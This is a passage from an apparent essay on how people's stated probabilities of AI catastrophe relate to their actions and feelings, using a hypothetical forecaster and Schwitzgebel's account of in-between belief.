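Ada might never say 17.6% unless she does the calculation. If Grace is right about how people hold evidence in mind, Ada may consider only one view at a time. If asked on many different days, she might say "80%" on one day in five and "2%" on the others. Her answers would average 17.6%, although she had never felt 17.6% confident.

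Ada also illustrates Yudkowsky's complaint about people who share a number. Her colleague Ben says 17.6% too, but he thinks everything depends on whether governments cooperate. If someone proved that capable AI is easy to control, Ada would lower her estimate to 2%, while Ben might not change his at all. An interviewer would learn more about both by asking what would change their minds than by asking for more precise estimates.

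### When her words and her conduct disagree

Ada says the probability of AI catastrophe is 17.6% whenever someone asks her, but she still pays into a pension, because a 17.6% risk gives her little reason to stop. If £1,000 saved today would be worth £2,000 when she retires, the risk cuts its expected value to £1,648, which is still a good return. At 2% the expected value would be £1,960, and she would save in either case.

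Much of what people do says equally little about the probability they hold. Robins told Shapira that he would support largely the same policies at 1%, 5% or even 15%. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, Shapira calls himself a techno-optimist in the short term, which is consistent with a 50% estimate if he expects some very good years before things go wrong. Moods can mislead too. One forum user remarked that many AI safety researchers are cheerful and never mention how dangerous things are, but that some of them say, when asked, that everyone will probably die.

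To find a real conflict, we need choices that someone who puts the risk at 17.6% would make differently from someone who puts it at 2%. Suppose Ada has always said that anyone who puts the risk above 5% should take a pay cut to work on preventing it. Her employer offers her such a job, and she easily turns it down. News of AI accidents bores her, and she is surprised when a colleague admits to being frightened. Yet she sincerely and skilfully defends her 17.6% estimate against anyone who calls it too high.

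The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has an account of such cases for outright belief. He holds that believing something is having a cluster of dispositions, such as being inclined to say it, to act on it and to be surprised if it turns out to be false. Someone may have only part of the cluster. In his best-known example, Juliet sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, but she is surprised when a Black student says something clever. Schwitzgebel thinks she is in an in-between state, in which it is not quite right to say either that she believes in equal intelligence or that she doesn't. The way to describe this state is to say which dispositions she has and which she lacks. It differs from being unsure, because an unsure person hedges while Juliet argues her case without hesitation.

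The account extends fairly naturally to credences. The dispositions that go with a credence of 17.6% would include saying "about one in six", accepting bets at roughly those odds and taking the danger as seriously as other dangers of that size. Ada has the first disposition, but her choices and feelings are more like those of someone with a credence of 2%. On this account, she has no single credence to know. An accurate report would be something like "I argue as if the chance were one in six, but I live as if it were one in fifty." Reporting a compromise figure of 10% would be a mistake, because she neither talks nor acts like someone with that credence.

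Followers of Ramsey would say that Ada's credence is about 2% and that she misreports it. Someone who thinks that considered judgement determines what a person believes would say that it is 17.6% and that she fails to act on it. Carlsmith's comparison with death is a good reason not to give feelings too much weight. Many people feel immortal and put off making a will, but nobody concludes that they are unsure that they will die. They do, however, act on their mortality in other ways, such as by buying life insurance. If Ada never acted on the 17.6% figure, a credence of 2% would describe her better than an in-between state would. If she voted for strict regulation of AI and gave money to prevent a catastrophe, and failed to act on the figure only when it came to the job, Schwitzgebel's description would fit her well.

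Her words and conduct could also agree for the wrong reason. A forecaster who tracks his own p(doom) wrote that when it rose from 70% to 80%, he thought extra hard about whether he was doing the most helpful things he could. When it later fell to 60%, he became more confident that his work could succeed, but then he wondered whether feeling more hopeful about his work had lowered the number instead. If so, his words and conduct matched only because both followed his mood.
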